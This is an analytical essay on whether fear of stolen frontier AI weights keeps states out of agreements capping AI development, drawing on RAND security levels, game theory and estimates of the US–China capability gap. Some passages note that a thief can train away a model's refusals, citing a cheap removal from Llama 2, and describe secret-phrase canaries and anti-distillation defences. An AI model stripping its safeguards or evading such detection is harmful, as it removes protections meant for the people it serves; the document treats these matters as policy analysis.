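# Whether fear of stolen AI models keeps states out of agreements to limit AI

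## The argument and the terms it uses

A limit agreement is an agreement between states to cap or slow the development of AI capabilities. Researchers have drafted such agreements in some detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one basic calculation on a chip, and 10²⁴ FLOP is about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025.

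Suppose the two governments sign and keep their word, and their companies stop at the models they already have. The intelligence service of a third country, which has not signed, then breaks into a data centre in one of the two countries, or recruits an engineer there, and copies the files that hold the most capable model. The third country can now run that model on its own chips and, because it has promised nothing, train it further. A year or two later it may have the best AI in the world. A government that foresees this may decide not to sign.

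An outsider to the agreement would be a problem even if nobody stole anything. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that the next closest developer would undermine a US–China deal without global enforcement, likely in a couple of years. Those estimates don't account for theft. Theft could shorten the couple of years to the time it takes to copy the model's files and find enough chips, so its main effect is to make outsiders a problem sooner.

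### What a thief would take

The files in the example contain the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers little by little as a computer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable chips. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and compute means the chips and processing time needed to train or run models.

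*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, treats weights as among a developer's most valuable assets because using a stolen model takes far less than making one. A rival who wants to reproduce the weights needs the training data, the algorithmic improvements and a great deal of compute. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, a thief needs only compute to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the structure of the network before training starts. RAND put the cost of that compute at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. These prices are old now, but RAND's reasoning rests on the large gap between what a rival and a thief need.

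A member is a state that has accepted a limit agreement's restrictions, and an outsider is any other state. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the legal terms Party and non-Party. A country's lead is how far its best models are ahead of another country's, usually measured in months. Parity means that an outsider's best model is as capable as the members' best.

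### Theft, and three things that resemble it

Weight theft means copying a model's weights without the developer's consent, by intrusion or through an insider. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. A Meta language model appeared online in March 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both leaks became public, so they are imperfect examples of the theft a government would fear. The short list of known cases is weak evidence that theft is rare, because a foreign service that copied a frontier model would have every reason to keep it secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

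Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, which transfers some capability without the weights. The usual example is DeepSeek, which is suspected of training R1 partly on the outputs of OpenAI's o1. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that he had not seen anyone demonstrate this conclusively, and that R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes of attack on weights, so its subject is somewhat wider than weight theft in the strict sense. Distillation and weight theft call for different defences, because someone who distils a model only needs to query it as a customer does, and securing the data centre doesn't prevent that.

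Research methods can leak too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and notes that some of these can be passed on in a brief conversation or picked up from a glimpse of a screen. An engineer who joins a foreign competitor and explains how the old employer arranged its training has handed over a method without copying a file. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of such secrets would cost too much. He is more hopeful about protecting weights, which fill terabytes and which almost nobody, even inside the company, needs to handle directly. A method alone doesn't give its new owner a working model, because training one still takes compute. But an outsider that already has a stolen model and wants to improve on it will need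 methods as well as chips.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the figures that Scher and colleagues use, five times their proposed cap. An outsider can therefore legally get, for free, a model trained with more compute than a member could use for a new one. RAND leaves published models out of its analysis because there is no point in guarding a copy of something everybody has. This means that the value of theft depends on the gap between the best published model and the best secret one. The wider this gap is when an agreement starts, the more a thief gains, and if it is wide enough a single theft provides most of a lead.

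### Five levels of protection

Some attackers can steal a model's weights more easily than others. RAND defined five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last and including the measures of the levels below it.

- **SL1** can likely stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers.
- **SL2** can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals.
- **SL3** can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
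- **SL4** can likely stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- **SL5** could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how badly the attacker wants to succeed, and less in who the attacker is. RAND intends SL4 to stop the sort of operation that a top cyber power can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 to stop the sort it can carry out only a handful of times. Stealing the world's best model while its owners have agreed to stop advancing would probably be one of that handful. So if the state outside the agreement is a major power, the model would need SL5 protection, which RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve. If that state has only a modest intelligence service, SL4 or even SL3 might be enough.

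The top levels are less settled than the list suggests, because RAND's experts disagreed about what would stop the most capable attackers. Some thought that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3.

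### The four premises

Set out in steps, the argument that fear of theft keeps states out of limit agreements has four premises.

1. Outsiders can obtain members' frontier weights.
2. The weights bring them to parity or beyond.
3. A state that accepted limits is then worse off than if it had stayed out.
4. States reason this way, and it decides whether they join.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Premise 1 is about security, where the thief has the advantage, because if several companies in two countries hold models of similar strength, a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. Premise 2 is easier to support for parity than for going beyond it. With enough chips, a stolen model performs exactly as well as the original, which is parity or close to it. To go beyond parity, the outsider has to improve the model with its own compute and researchers.

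Premise 3 is the one most easily misread, because it is a comparison. Theft also happens when there is no agreement. Write V(join, theft) for how well a state fares if it joins and an outsider then steals a frontier model, and V(refuse, theft) for how well it fares if it refuses and the outsider steals one anyway. Premise 3 is the claim that

V(join, theft) < V(refuse, theft).

A member is surely worse off when someone steals its model, so V(join, theft) < V(join, no theft). That is no reason to refuse to join, because a state that expects theft whether or not it joins cannot count the theft against joining.

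Suppose country A is twelve months ahead of country C when C steals A's best model. A loses that lead whether or not it has signed an agreement to limit AI. If A hasn't signed, its companies keep working and open a new lead if they work faster than C's, though C may steal that too. If A has signed, its companies are standing still, and any progress C makes puts C ahead. By signing, A gives up the difference between these two outcomes, which doesn't include the original twelve months.

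The size of the difference depends on how quickly A could have rebuilt a lead, whether it could have kept the new models secure, whether it would discover the theft, and whether the agreement would then let it resume training. A might also value the restraint itself, because a government that thinks an unrestrained race could end in catastrophe may prefer being level with C while AI develops slowly to being slightly ahead while it develops quickly. The ease of theft is therefore not enough to establish premise 3, though none of this shows that the premise is false.

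Joining an agreement may change the chance of theft as well as its consequences. Scher and colleagues concede that verification under their agreement risks leaking sensitive information, which would make joining more dangerous, though a rule requiring members to guard their models better would make it safer. "Refusing" also means different things for different states. If the United States or China refuses, there is probably no agreement, whereas the others may go ahead without a smaller country. That country would then be an outsider, with whatever advantages and penalties the agreement attaches to that position.

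Premise 4 requires that fear of theft change a government's decision, which is a stronger claim than that officials worry about theft. Governments have other reasons to refuse an agreement. They may want to win, dislike international regulation in general, or doubt that the other members will comply. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. This makes joining an assurance problem, in which each party would restrain itself if it were sure enough that the others would. Doubt about the other members is different from fear of theft by an outside state that has promised nothing, because that fear would remain even if the members trusted each other completely.

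Members of an agreement can also steal models. The United States and China, which would be the leading members of most proposed agreements, are among the states best able to do so. Brundage recalls that Chinese hackers took millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. A member that steals its partner's model can catch up, but it is still bound by the cap, so it has to break the agreement a second time, by training in secret, to get ahead. Outsiders are the main concern because they can keep training openly after the theft, although a member with a stolen model and a hidden data centre would be nearly as bad.

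### Where matters stood in December 2026

No agreement capping frontier capabilities is in force. The closest is a dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel through which each can contact the other about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit later that month, he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human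 control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this. These measures may all be useful, but none of them limits how large a model either country can train.

A cap did not look close either. In Shenzhen, President Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. SI stands for superintelligence, his administration's name for AI. The United Nations has two newer bodies, a scientific panel and a dialogue on governance. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building shared agreement. The dialogue next meets in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

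Companies have gone a little further than governments. Several of their leaders have endorsed pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in an essay of 30 November that his company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He also wrote that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make the weights harder to steal. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans. However, Anthropic's delay does not bind any state, and OpenAI's limits are still a proposal.

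So no government has yet had to decide whether to join a binding cap while an outsider wanted to steal its models, which means evidence for premise 4 has to be indirect. It can come from the reasons officials give for resisting weaker restrictions, and from what governments did when they signed other arms agreements knowing that spies were active and that some countries would stay out.

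## Joining a limit as an assurance problem

A government deciding whether to sign a limit agreement has to guess what other governments will do. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two situations of this kind, the isolation paradox and the assurance problem, in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper on how much a society should save for the future. In both, each of many players can cooperate or defect, and everybody prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. In the isolation paradox, a player does better by defecting whatever the others do. In the assurance problem, a player does better by cooperating if all the others cooperate, and by defecting if even one doesn't.

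Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, puts the difference into a single inequality. Let γ be the share of players who cooperate, and let u(C, γ) and u(D, γ) be what a player gets from cooperating and from defecting. Whenever γ is below 1, defecting pays better in both games. At γ = 1 they part:

- isolation paradox: u(D, 1) > u(C, 1)
- assurance problem: u(C, 1) > u(D, 1)

In Sen's assurance problem, a single defector is enough to undermine cooperation. A limit agreement is probably less strict, because a country with no large data centres can ignore a cap without undermining it for the others. But an outsider that steals a frontier model and has the chips to develop it further may be enough to undermine the agreement alone.

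### Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma and chicken

With two players, the isolation paradox is the prisoner's dilemma, and the assurance problem is the stag hunt. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, takes the stag hunt from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit, which he likes less than stag, and the others get nothing. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash.

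The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with state A's ranking first and state B's second. An outcome is stable if neither state would gain by changing only its own choice.

| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A restrains, B races | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 4 |
| A races, B restrains | 3, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
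| Stable outcomes | Both restrain, or both race | Both race | One restrains and the other races |

Officials sometimes rank outcomes in this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither country would build, so its author could not have recognised the situation as a stag hunt, if it was one.

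AI is a stag hunt only if a state prefers shared restraint to racing alone. It might do so because it fears losing control of the systems it would build, or because it doubts that winning would bring much. In a prisoner's dilemma, the state thinks that racing alone would be better than shared restraint, perhaps because it would bring lasting military dominance, and that holding back alone would be worse than a race.

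In Chicken, each state would rather let the other race alone than race against it. A government could have this preference if it thought that two hurried programmes would probably end in nuclear war or in AI that nobody controls, whereas a state racing alone could be careful. If a lone racer were just as likely to lose control, giving way would not reduce that danger. If states did have these preferences, fear of theft would give them a reason to hold back, because they would expect somebody else to race.

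Small changes in what a government believes can turn one game into another. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They start with a prisoner's dilemma that reflects the view of people who favour racing: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because racing makes catastrophes more likely, but the game stays the same because the order of the outcomes does not change. Next they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, since the first state to build AGI may not end up dominating the others, partly because a rival could steal its weights. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of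 cooperating, which makes the game a stag hunt.

They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, but the order is enough to show that the argument depends mostly on the final step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Before that step, racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, so a state with the slightest doubt about its rival still does better by racing. Only the increase gives it a reason to risk restraint, and a government that expects little from cooperation will not accept that mutual restraint is worth more.

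In *GT-HARMBENCH*, a set of scenarios for testing how AI models behave towards one another, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) link capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. A limit agreement involves both. They also had a language model match 604 AI risks with six standard games, and it matched each risk with three games on average. Because they had asked for inclusive matching, the average is weak evidence of how ambiguous the risks really are, but it is a reason not to treat AI as a single game.

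James Fearon goes further in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* and objects to sorting international problems into different games at all. States can always arrange an arms or trade treaty in many ways, so they must first bargain over which version to adopt and then enforce it, and enforcement resembles a prisoner's dilemma. This fits AI fairly well. The United States and China could both want a limit and still fail to agree on one, because a cap at the level of today's best models preserves the leader's advantage, while a higher cap gives the country behind time to catch up. The games are still useful for the narrower task of working out why a particular state refuses terms already proposed.

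### Free riding

A state free-rides if it prefers to stay out of an agreement while others restrain themselves, even though it trusts them completely. It enjoys the safety their restraint provides and lets its own companies carry on.

One way to distinguish free riding from an assurance problem is to ask what a government would do if it were convinced that every other state would comply and that nobody could steal a model. A government that had stayed out for lack of assurance would sign, while a free rider would be even more comfortable staying out.

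Mainly smaller countries can free-ride by refusing to sign, because if the United States or China stayed out, the result would probably be a race. To free-ride, either of those two powers would have to sign and then train models in secret.

Doubt and free riding also call for different remedies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which provides information about whether a state is complying, from enforcement, which makes non-compliance less attractive. Information can reassure a state that doubts the others, but a free rider needs a penalty or a reward, such as losing or gaining access to advanced chips. Better security in members' data centres is mostly a remedy for doubt, although it would also give an outsider that was counting on stealing a model less reason to stay out.

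### How an outsider lowers confidence

Hunters who all prefer stag can still doubt one another. Jervis gives three reasons why a hunter might leave his post: he may not understand the situation, he may be unable to control himself when he sees a rabbit, or he may fear that another member of the group is unreliable. The last reason matters most here, because it means that a third party, such as an outsider that steals models, can keep two honest states from cooperating.

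The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth a = 4 to a state, racing is worth b = 2, and restraint that fails is worth 0. The state's partner complies with probability p, and an outsider steals a frontier model and overtakes the members with probability q. If the two events are independent, restraint succeeds with probability p(1 − q), and the state joins if

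p(1 − q)a ≥ b.

If the partner is fairly reliable (p = 0.8) and q = 0.2, joining is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.56, more than the 2 from racing, so the state joins. If q rises to 0.5, joining is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.6, so the state refuses. The state switches from joining to refusing at q = 0.375.

Now make the partner perfectly honest, so that p = 1. The state still has too little confidence to join if q is above 0.5, and inspecting its partner for hidden training runs would do nothing about that. Several outsiders make things worse. With p = 0.8 and three outsiders, each with an independent 0.2 chance of stealing a model and overtaking, joining is worth about 1.64. (In practice the chances would not be independent, since the same badly guarded copy could serve all three.)

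The outsider can also lower p. Jervis points out that when a hunter voices his suspicions, the others become more likely to expect him to defect, and so more likely to defect themselves. At p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, joining is worth 2.24. If one government worries publicly about theft, its partner comes to expect it to withdraw, and p falls to 0.7, then joining is worth 1.96 and the agreement fails. This can happen even if neither government has done anything wrong and the outsider has not yet stolen anything.

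States can influence p. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) analyses costly signals, gestures that a state planning to exploit its partner would be reluctant to make. Opening a military data centre to foreign inspectors might be one. Kydd's main result is that such signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. However, signals between members do not change q. To lower q, members have to guard their models better, deter the outsider or persuade it to join.

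The value of 0 for failed restraint also matters a good deal. Jervis thinks that fear of being exploited drives states' mistrust more than anything else, and that a state that can withstand being cheated can wait and see what others do. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that America had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. A member of a limit agreement would have some margin if it could detect a theft early and had the right to resume training. If that made failed restraint worth 1 instead of 0, then at p = 0.8 and q = 0.5 joining would be worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, and the state would join after all. A long lead provides the same kind of margin against an outsider that trains its own models, but theft can remove the lead before a member has time to react.

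The value of b reflects how a government feels about racing. A government that thinks a race would probably end badly might set b at 1, and would then join even if q were 0.5 and failed restraint were worth nothing. The condition treats b as fixed, but thieves can also steal from a racing state, and counting those thefts can change whether joining is the better choice.

### States that see little danger in racing

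All of this assumes that the state would rather restrain itself alongside its partner than race alone. A government that sees no great danger in AI and a large benefit in leading may prefer to race alone. It is then in a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance by itself can't solve.

Suppose that racing while the partner complies is worth 6 in the example, and that there is no theft. If the partner complies with probability p, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 6p + 2(1 − p), or 4p + 2. Racing is therefore worth 2 more at every value of p. A more trustworthy partner raises the value of both choices equally, so the state still prefers to race.

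How much danger is enough to change this? Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on chips that could prove how their owners use them, offer a rough answer. They set the value of mutual restraint at 1 and treat losing the race and suffering a catastrophe as equally bad, at 0. Let W be the value of winning, d the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and s the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. Cheating does not pay if

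W(1 − d)s < 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, which Aarne and Petrie consider reasonable, the agreement holds as long as s is below 0.74. For a government that sees no danger, d is 0 and the threshold falls to 0.67. If that government also puts W at 2, the threshold is 0.5, so it expects to gain from cheating whenever cheating is more likely than not to succeed. They apply the same reasoning to the decision to join. A leader that puts W at 1.5 and gives itself an 80 percent chance of winning would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about one in six.

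Their figure for d draws on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Ministers may think the danger much smaller. Aarne and Petrie reply that governments who saw little risk would hardly be negotiating an agreement. That is probably right for most of them, but a government can also negotiate in the hope of slowing a rival down. Aarne and Petrie also concede that states would likely prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI, and correcting for this makes cheating more tempting.

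Jervis notes that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely can be analysed much like a stag hunt, since a player who cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. An AI limit might work this way if members could detect a forbidden training run within weeks and respond to it. But a state that expects the winner of the race to dominate everyone else permanently has no later round to worry about, and those who most want to race tend to expect that outcome.

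A state that prefers racing alone to mutual restraint would join a limit only if it faced penalties large enough to reverse that preference. Perfect security against model theft would not persuade it to join, because fear of theft isn't why it refuses. It might still cite that fear, since it is a more respectable reason for refusing than the wish to win.

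## How close to parity stolen weights bring an outsider

Here q is the chance that an outsider both steals a frontier model and overtakes the members. A country with a first-rate intelligence service could probably steal one, but overtaking the members is much harder.

### How well developers guard their weights

In 2025 Brundage expected that AI companies' security would not stop a sophisticated state from stealing the extremely powerful systems that would soon exist. Companies tighten their security gradually, doing as much as they think they can. They acknowledged that this fell short. Some said they were working towards protection against such states, and others did not aim for it at all. Brundage blames competition, because when no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest rival, none can accept a precaution that slows its research by half.

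The guess that most developers are between SL2 and SL3 goes back at least to February 2024, when the head of the non-profit Palisade Research made it in a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. If he was right, most developers could not have withstood even a moderately resourced state operation. But he had left Anthropic in 2022 and was judging from outside. He also said that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people in two years, so his guess may not hold for 2026.

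At least one developer, Anthropic, has improved its security since then, if the isolated clusters that Amodei described in November 2026 work as intended. It is hard to tell from outside what level of RAND's scale Anthropic reaches with them, and they don't protect other companies' models. The Palisade talk cites a RAND estimate that the research needed for SL5 might take as long as five years, so it would be surprising if anyone had reached that level already. Premise 1 therefore probably holds for a major power that gives the theft top priority, but it is less certain for a country with a modest intelligence service.

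### Whether a state has already done it

In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), an opinion column published a few days later, said that nobody had copied any weights, but the columnist could only have known that nobody had publicly alleged it. In the same month, Security Management magazine reported, Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a model with advanced cyber skills that it was keeping from general release. Such access is a breach, but it doesn't require copying the weights. Press coverage later in the year was still mostly about distillation and chips, so it seems nobody had publicly confirmed by December 2026 that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights.

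That is weak evidence, since a successful theft would probably stay secret. Brundage points out that a company has little reason to announce a breach, since it may never face consequences if the public doesn't hear about it. Banerjee notes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that exposure would harm the thief diplomatically and lead developers to guard their next models more closely. According to the Palisade talk, most of the targets listed in leaked records of the US National Security Agency never appeared in public disclosures, which supports what RAND's experts said about undisclosed attacks.

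### What a thief gets and what it lacks

A thief can run the stolen model and can also train away the refusals that the developer built in. Palisade spent a few hundred dollars removing the refusals from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published.

A state that stole a model would find it harder to make money from it. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Selling access would also expose the theft, because a developer can train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, and then try the phrase on any service it suspects. A state that wants to hide its theft therefore has to keep the model mostly to itself, but it could still use the model for many military and intelligence purposes.

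In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025), Lennart Heim, then at RAND, explained how China trained competitive models despite American export controls. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make a flagship product, he wrote, but it can't make many of them or reach much of the market. The comparison also fits a stolen model. The thief skips the training and only has to run the model, but it may be able to run thousands of copies where the developer runs millions.

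Having few chips can also make each answer worse. Many recent models do better when they reason for longer before answering, which takes more compute. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing at OpenAI, point out in *AI and International Security* that some tasks are impossible for a model at low effort but achievable at high effort. A thief that has to ration its chips may therefore get poorer results from identical weights. How much this would matter between states is uncertain. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question how far a nation's compute for running models will shape its economic growth and military advantage. A few thousand copies might be enough for an intelligence agency looking for flaws in an enemy's software, but they would not do much for an economy.

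Apart from the architecture, the weights contain little about the methods used to make them, though Banerjee allows that a model trained on the company's internal documents might repeat what it learned from them. He also suspects that an intruder skilled enough to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the research secrets too. If so, thefts of weights alone may be rarer in practice than in arguments about theft.

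Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has put numbers on what those secrets cost to produce. It estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. Experiments, synthetic data and basic research took most of the rest. For its next model, a thief has to pay for such experiments itself, unless it stole the results of those too. (The estimate covers one company in one year, and others may divide their spending differently.)

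### How quickly a stolen copy ages

A stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the developers keep improving their models. Models that nobody has stolen can fall behind too. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index when it came out in July 2026. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

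Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. Suppose a spy had copied GPT-5 on the day OpenAI released it, 7 August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index, and Qwen3, a Chinese model that anyone could download, scored about 146, so the spy's government would have gained about 4 points. On 20 April 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored almost 152, and three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158. After eight and a half months, the stolen model would have been 8 points behind the frontier and no better than one that anyone could download. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the initial gain might have been smaller or larger than 4 points.

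If every developer had stopped on the day of the theft, GPT-5 would still have been the best model in the world in April 2026, and the spy's government would still have had it. During a race, an outsider that relies on theft has to steal again every few months and risks being caught each time, but once the members of an agreement have stopped, one theft is enough for as long as the agreement lasts.

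### The American lead over China

If China were the outsider, the most it could gain from copying America's best model would be the gap between the two countries' best models. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, collected several estimates of that gap to ask what would happen to Chinese AI if the US slowed down. The estimates measure different things.

The figure of about seven months comes from Epoch AI, which compares the scores of publicly released models. Chinese models have trailed by that much on average since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk adds two months because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The two months are a personal guess, but some upward adjustment makes sense.

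A gap like this is normally the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. A government considering stopping needs the forward-looking figure, which is a forecast and depends on what the follower can still obtain.

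The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, starts from compute instead. The top American companies have about 16 times as much of it as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Going by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, ChinaTalk reports, the institute expects an advantage of that size to produce a lead of about 13 months. If every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, the arithmetic is simple. Sixteen is four doublings, so

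13 months ÷ 4 = 3.25 months per doubling.

The observed gap is only about half of 13 months, so something must be helping the Chinese companies. The institute attributes about 6.5 months to distillation. It calibrated this estimate on the little evidence available, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1. At 3.25 months per doubling, 6.5 months is two doublings of compute, which agrees with the claim by the non-profit 80,000 Hours that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

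The figures fit together, perhaps too neatly. Subtracting the 6.5 months attributed to distillation from the 13 attributed to the compute gap leaves 6.5, close to Epoch's seven. But if the real lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk suggests, adding back 6.5 gives 15.5, more than the compute gap is supposed to explain. ChinaTalk also suggests that following a leader may help more than distillation alone, because a company that waits a few months can buy the same training data much more cheaply. That would push the total higher still. Either compute is worth more than 3.25 months per doubling, or distillation narrows the lead by less than the institute estimates, or the extra two months in ChinaTalk's figure are wrong.

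Others convert compute into months differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, while the institute's rate of 3.25 months per doubling would make it about 11 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a fivefold advantage to give a lead of only three to six months, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies. At the institute's rate, the lead would be seven and a half months. The institute's estimate falls between the other two, and the true figure could easily be half or twice that estimate.

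The evidence on distillation is thinner. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent by training it on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But a small model learning from a far stronger one has more to gain than a near-frontier model learning from a slightly better rival. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looks at what Chinese companies used Anthropic's Claude for and judges the effect very mixed. But Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that the gap might almost double without distillation, which is close to the institute's view.

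The lead may now be growing. Washington has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and American developers have made their models harder to distil. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the gap is likely to be up to nine months as a result, compared with three to six in September.

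A well-timed theft would probably save China about six to nine months, enough to reach parity, or somewhat more if the developer had not yet released the stolen model.

### What anyone can have for free

For a country with no strong AI industry, the value of stolen weights depends on how much better they are than the best model it can download. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Any country with suitable chips can therefore get within about half a year of the frontier by downloading open models, and theft would only close the remaining gap.

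This is one of the stronger objections to premise 2, and Banerjee makes a version of it. He thinks a state in the race might pay $100 million or more for a stolen model, but doubts it would be worth the money if free models are only a couple of months behind.

The objection weakens when developers hold models back. Epoch's four-month gap is based on public releases. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for models still in-house puts free models six months behind secret ones. ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would have American companies hold new models back longer for safety testing. If that added six months, a thief inside the developer's network could be a year ahead of anyone relying on free models. The gap might grow further, because the publishers of free models would have only older American models to learn from.

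Such a rule might be sensible for other reasons, and ChinaTalk thinks it would help preserve America's real lead. But it would also make theft more attractive. Defences against distillation have the same effect, because closing a legal or semi-legal route to a model's abilities makes the weights more worth stealing. Banerjee thinks the most valuable target would be an unreleased model that was already speeding up its developer's research.

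The future of free models under an agreement depends a lot on China, because most Chinese companies publish their best work. If China stayed out, they would probably keep publishing, and free models might catch up within months with the models that members kept private. Stealing a model would then save an outsider only that short wait. If China joined and its companies stopped as well, the best free model would improve only as much as smaller developers could manage. A gap of 8 points on the day of signing could then last for years, and theft might be a third country's only way to close it.

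### Drawing level and overtaking

Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. One of his reasons, according to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, was that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would make it difficult to surpass the original. *The Imitation Trap* compares this to the Soviet engineers whose superiors told them to copy an American microchip exactly, and who stayed in second place as a result. The Hindustan Times uses the image of a water-skier who can briefly go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it.

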